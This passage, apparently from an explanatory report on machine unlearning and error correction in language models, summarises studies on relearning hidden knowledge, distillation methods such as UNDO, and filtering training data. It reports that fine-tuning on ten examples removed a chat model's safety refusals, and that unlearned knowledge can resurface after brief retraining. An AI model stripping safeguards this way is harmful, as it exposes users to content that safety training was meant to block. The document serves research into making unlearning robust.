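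Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse than what a model learns in its original training. If so, TOFU is too easy a test, because the model also learns about TOFU's fictitious authors through fine-tuning. It would also mean that a developer can remove an error introduced by recent fine-tuning more thoroughly than one from the original training. Deeb and Roger warn that they have only one dataset of facts learned through fine-tuning.

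That dataset also shows how sensitive the test is to small flaws in the data. In an earlier version, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and the information seemed recoverable. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, the researchers replaced them, and the apparent recovery disappeared for gradient difference and training on wrong options.

In another experiment, the researchers made sure that the birthdays stayed in the weights. They taught the facts to the first half of the model's layers, then froze those layers and applied unlearning only to the second half. The retain set consisted of other people's birthdays, so unlearning had to hide particular birthdays and not the whole subject. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays was 35% after unlearning and returned to 83% after retraining. The relearning test can therefore uncover facts that were hidden person by person.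 It might still fail if training hid each fact in a different part of the model, so a low recovery rate doesn't prove that the facts were removed.

### Forgetting that reverses

An answer can also seem to vanish when nobody meant to remove it, and then return after a little training. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which a chat model that had refused every harmful request in a test refused none after training on ten examples. It seems implausible that ten examples could erase the effect of safety training, which may involve 100,000. The researchers' explanation is that the model still has the knowledge but has stopped applying it. They brought the refusals back by training the model on ten more requests, paired with refusals written by the original model. These examples closely resemble what was lost, so the experiment doesn't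 show that unrelated training would work.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence of that in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. They used gradient ascent to make Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code over 100 successive requests. They then briefly retrained it on the same abstracts and code. The second pair of rows below comes from a run with training steps six times as large.

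| Yi-6B | Forget set | Retain set | Common-sense questions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.9% | 65.5% | 73.1% | 39.6% |
| Unlearned, small steps | 9.1% | 6.2% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| The same, retrained | 80.0% | 64.9% | 70.2% | 39.9% |
| Unlearned, large steps | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.3% | 0.0% |
| The same, retrained | 2.1% | 1.8% | 19.7% | 0.0% |

The first column is weak evidence of hidden knowledge, because the retraining used the forget set and could have taught it again. With one of the other methods, accuracy on the forget set rose to 83.8%, above the original, so some of the gain must have been new learning. The last two columns are stronger evidence. The abstracts and code used for retraining contain few school mathematics problems and little everyday common sense, yet both abilities rose from zero or chance level almost exactly to their original levels. Brief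 retraining can't have taught these abilities from scratch, so unlearning must have masked them.

The two unlearned models give equally bad answers, but retraining shows that one of them had kept almost everything. Their activations already differed before retraining. Xu and colleagues measured how far the activations had shifted along their two main directions of variation, and found an average shift on the forget set of about 12 for the small steps and 133 for the large ones. They argue that a small change in the last layers can disrupt a model's output while leaving its deeper representations intact, whereas many large changes across all the layers damage those representations.

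Particular facts don't seem to return as easily as general abilities. Xu and colleagues found that retraining on the forget set restored accuracy fastest, while retraining on retained or unrelated material worked more slowly. In one hard case, they restricted unlearning to the most influential weights. Accuracy fell to 27.8% on the forget set, and it also dropped by 14 points on the retain set. Training on unrelated text then raised forget-set accuracy only to 31.5%. They call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", but they did not retrain this model on any of the forgotten material. In their main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore the rest.

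Ghosal and colleagues' account of masked links implies that some of the old answers a model loses when it learns new facts may be recoverable with a little further training. But an error that a correction has only masked could return when someone later fine-tunes the model for another purpose, so it would be sensible for developers to retest corrections after every later round of training.

### Copying the answers into a new model

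Training a second model to imitate an unlearned one may not pass on the hidden knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this on skills instead of facts. They tried to remove Korean from a small model that had learned English and Korean, and multiplication and division from another that had learned arithmetic.

Researchers first trained an ideal model, which never saw the unwanted material. They then trained two student models to reproduce its output probabilities on both wanted and unwanted material. One student started as the original model, which had the unwanted skill, and the other started from random weights. Both came to match the ideal model almost perfectly. When the researchers retrained all three on the unwanted material, the student that started with the skill regained it quickly. The student that started from random weights learned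 it about as slowly as the ideal model did.

This is the clearest demonstration that a model's answers can't show whether it has lost knowledge. The two students gave nearly the same output on everything the researchers trained them to match, but only one had the skill stored in its weights. If the same holds for facts, a model could answer Ghent with exactly the same probabilities as a model that never learned Brussels, and still go back to answering Brussels more easily.

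No ideal model exists in practice, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model in its place. They made it with gradient difference, RMU, or a method that makes every output equally likely on the forget set, and then trained a fresh model to imitate it. The copies resisted relearning much better than the unlearned models, and in some cases almost as well as a model that had never seen the material.

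Training a fresh copy is expensive. A cheaper version, UNDO, starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale and $\alpha$ determines how much of the old weights to give up. Training then repairs the damage by imitating the unlearned model. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant to relearning as a model trained from the beginning on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the computing cost.

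Applied to correction, this would mean training in "Ghent" and then training new weights to copy the model's output. The copy would learn only what the corrected model outputs on the text used for copying, so it would lose hidden errors but could also lose true facts that never come up in that text. If the corrected model still answers "Brussels" 15% of the time, a faithful copy will too. A whole language or arithmetic operation is also much larger than one birthplace, so whether copying works for single facts is an open question.

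### Leaving the text out of training

The surest way to keep an answer out of a model is to leave it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text on a hazardous subject and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining data. These models resisted retraining more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in their prompt. This is a drawback for safety but an advantage for correction, because a developer correcting a model wants it to accept the right answer.

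Filtering can't repair an existing model, and it suits broad subjects better than single errors. A list of keywords picks out most documents about a field of biology, but a false birthplace may appear only in a few scattered sentences, in documents that are otherwise accurate and useful. Some errors also don't come from a false statement in the training data. If Model C answers Brussels because many people with names like Marrant's come from there, a filter would find no false statement about Marrant to remove, and a model trained on the filtered data would probably make the same mistake.
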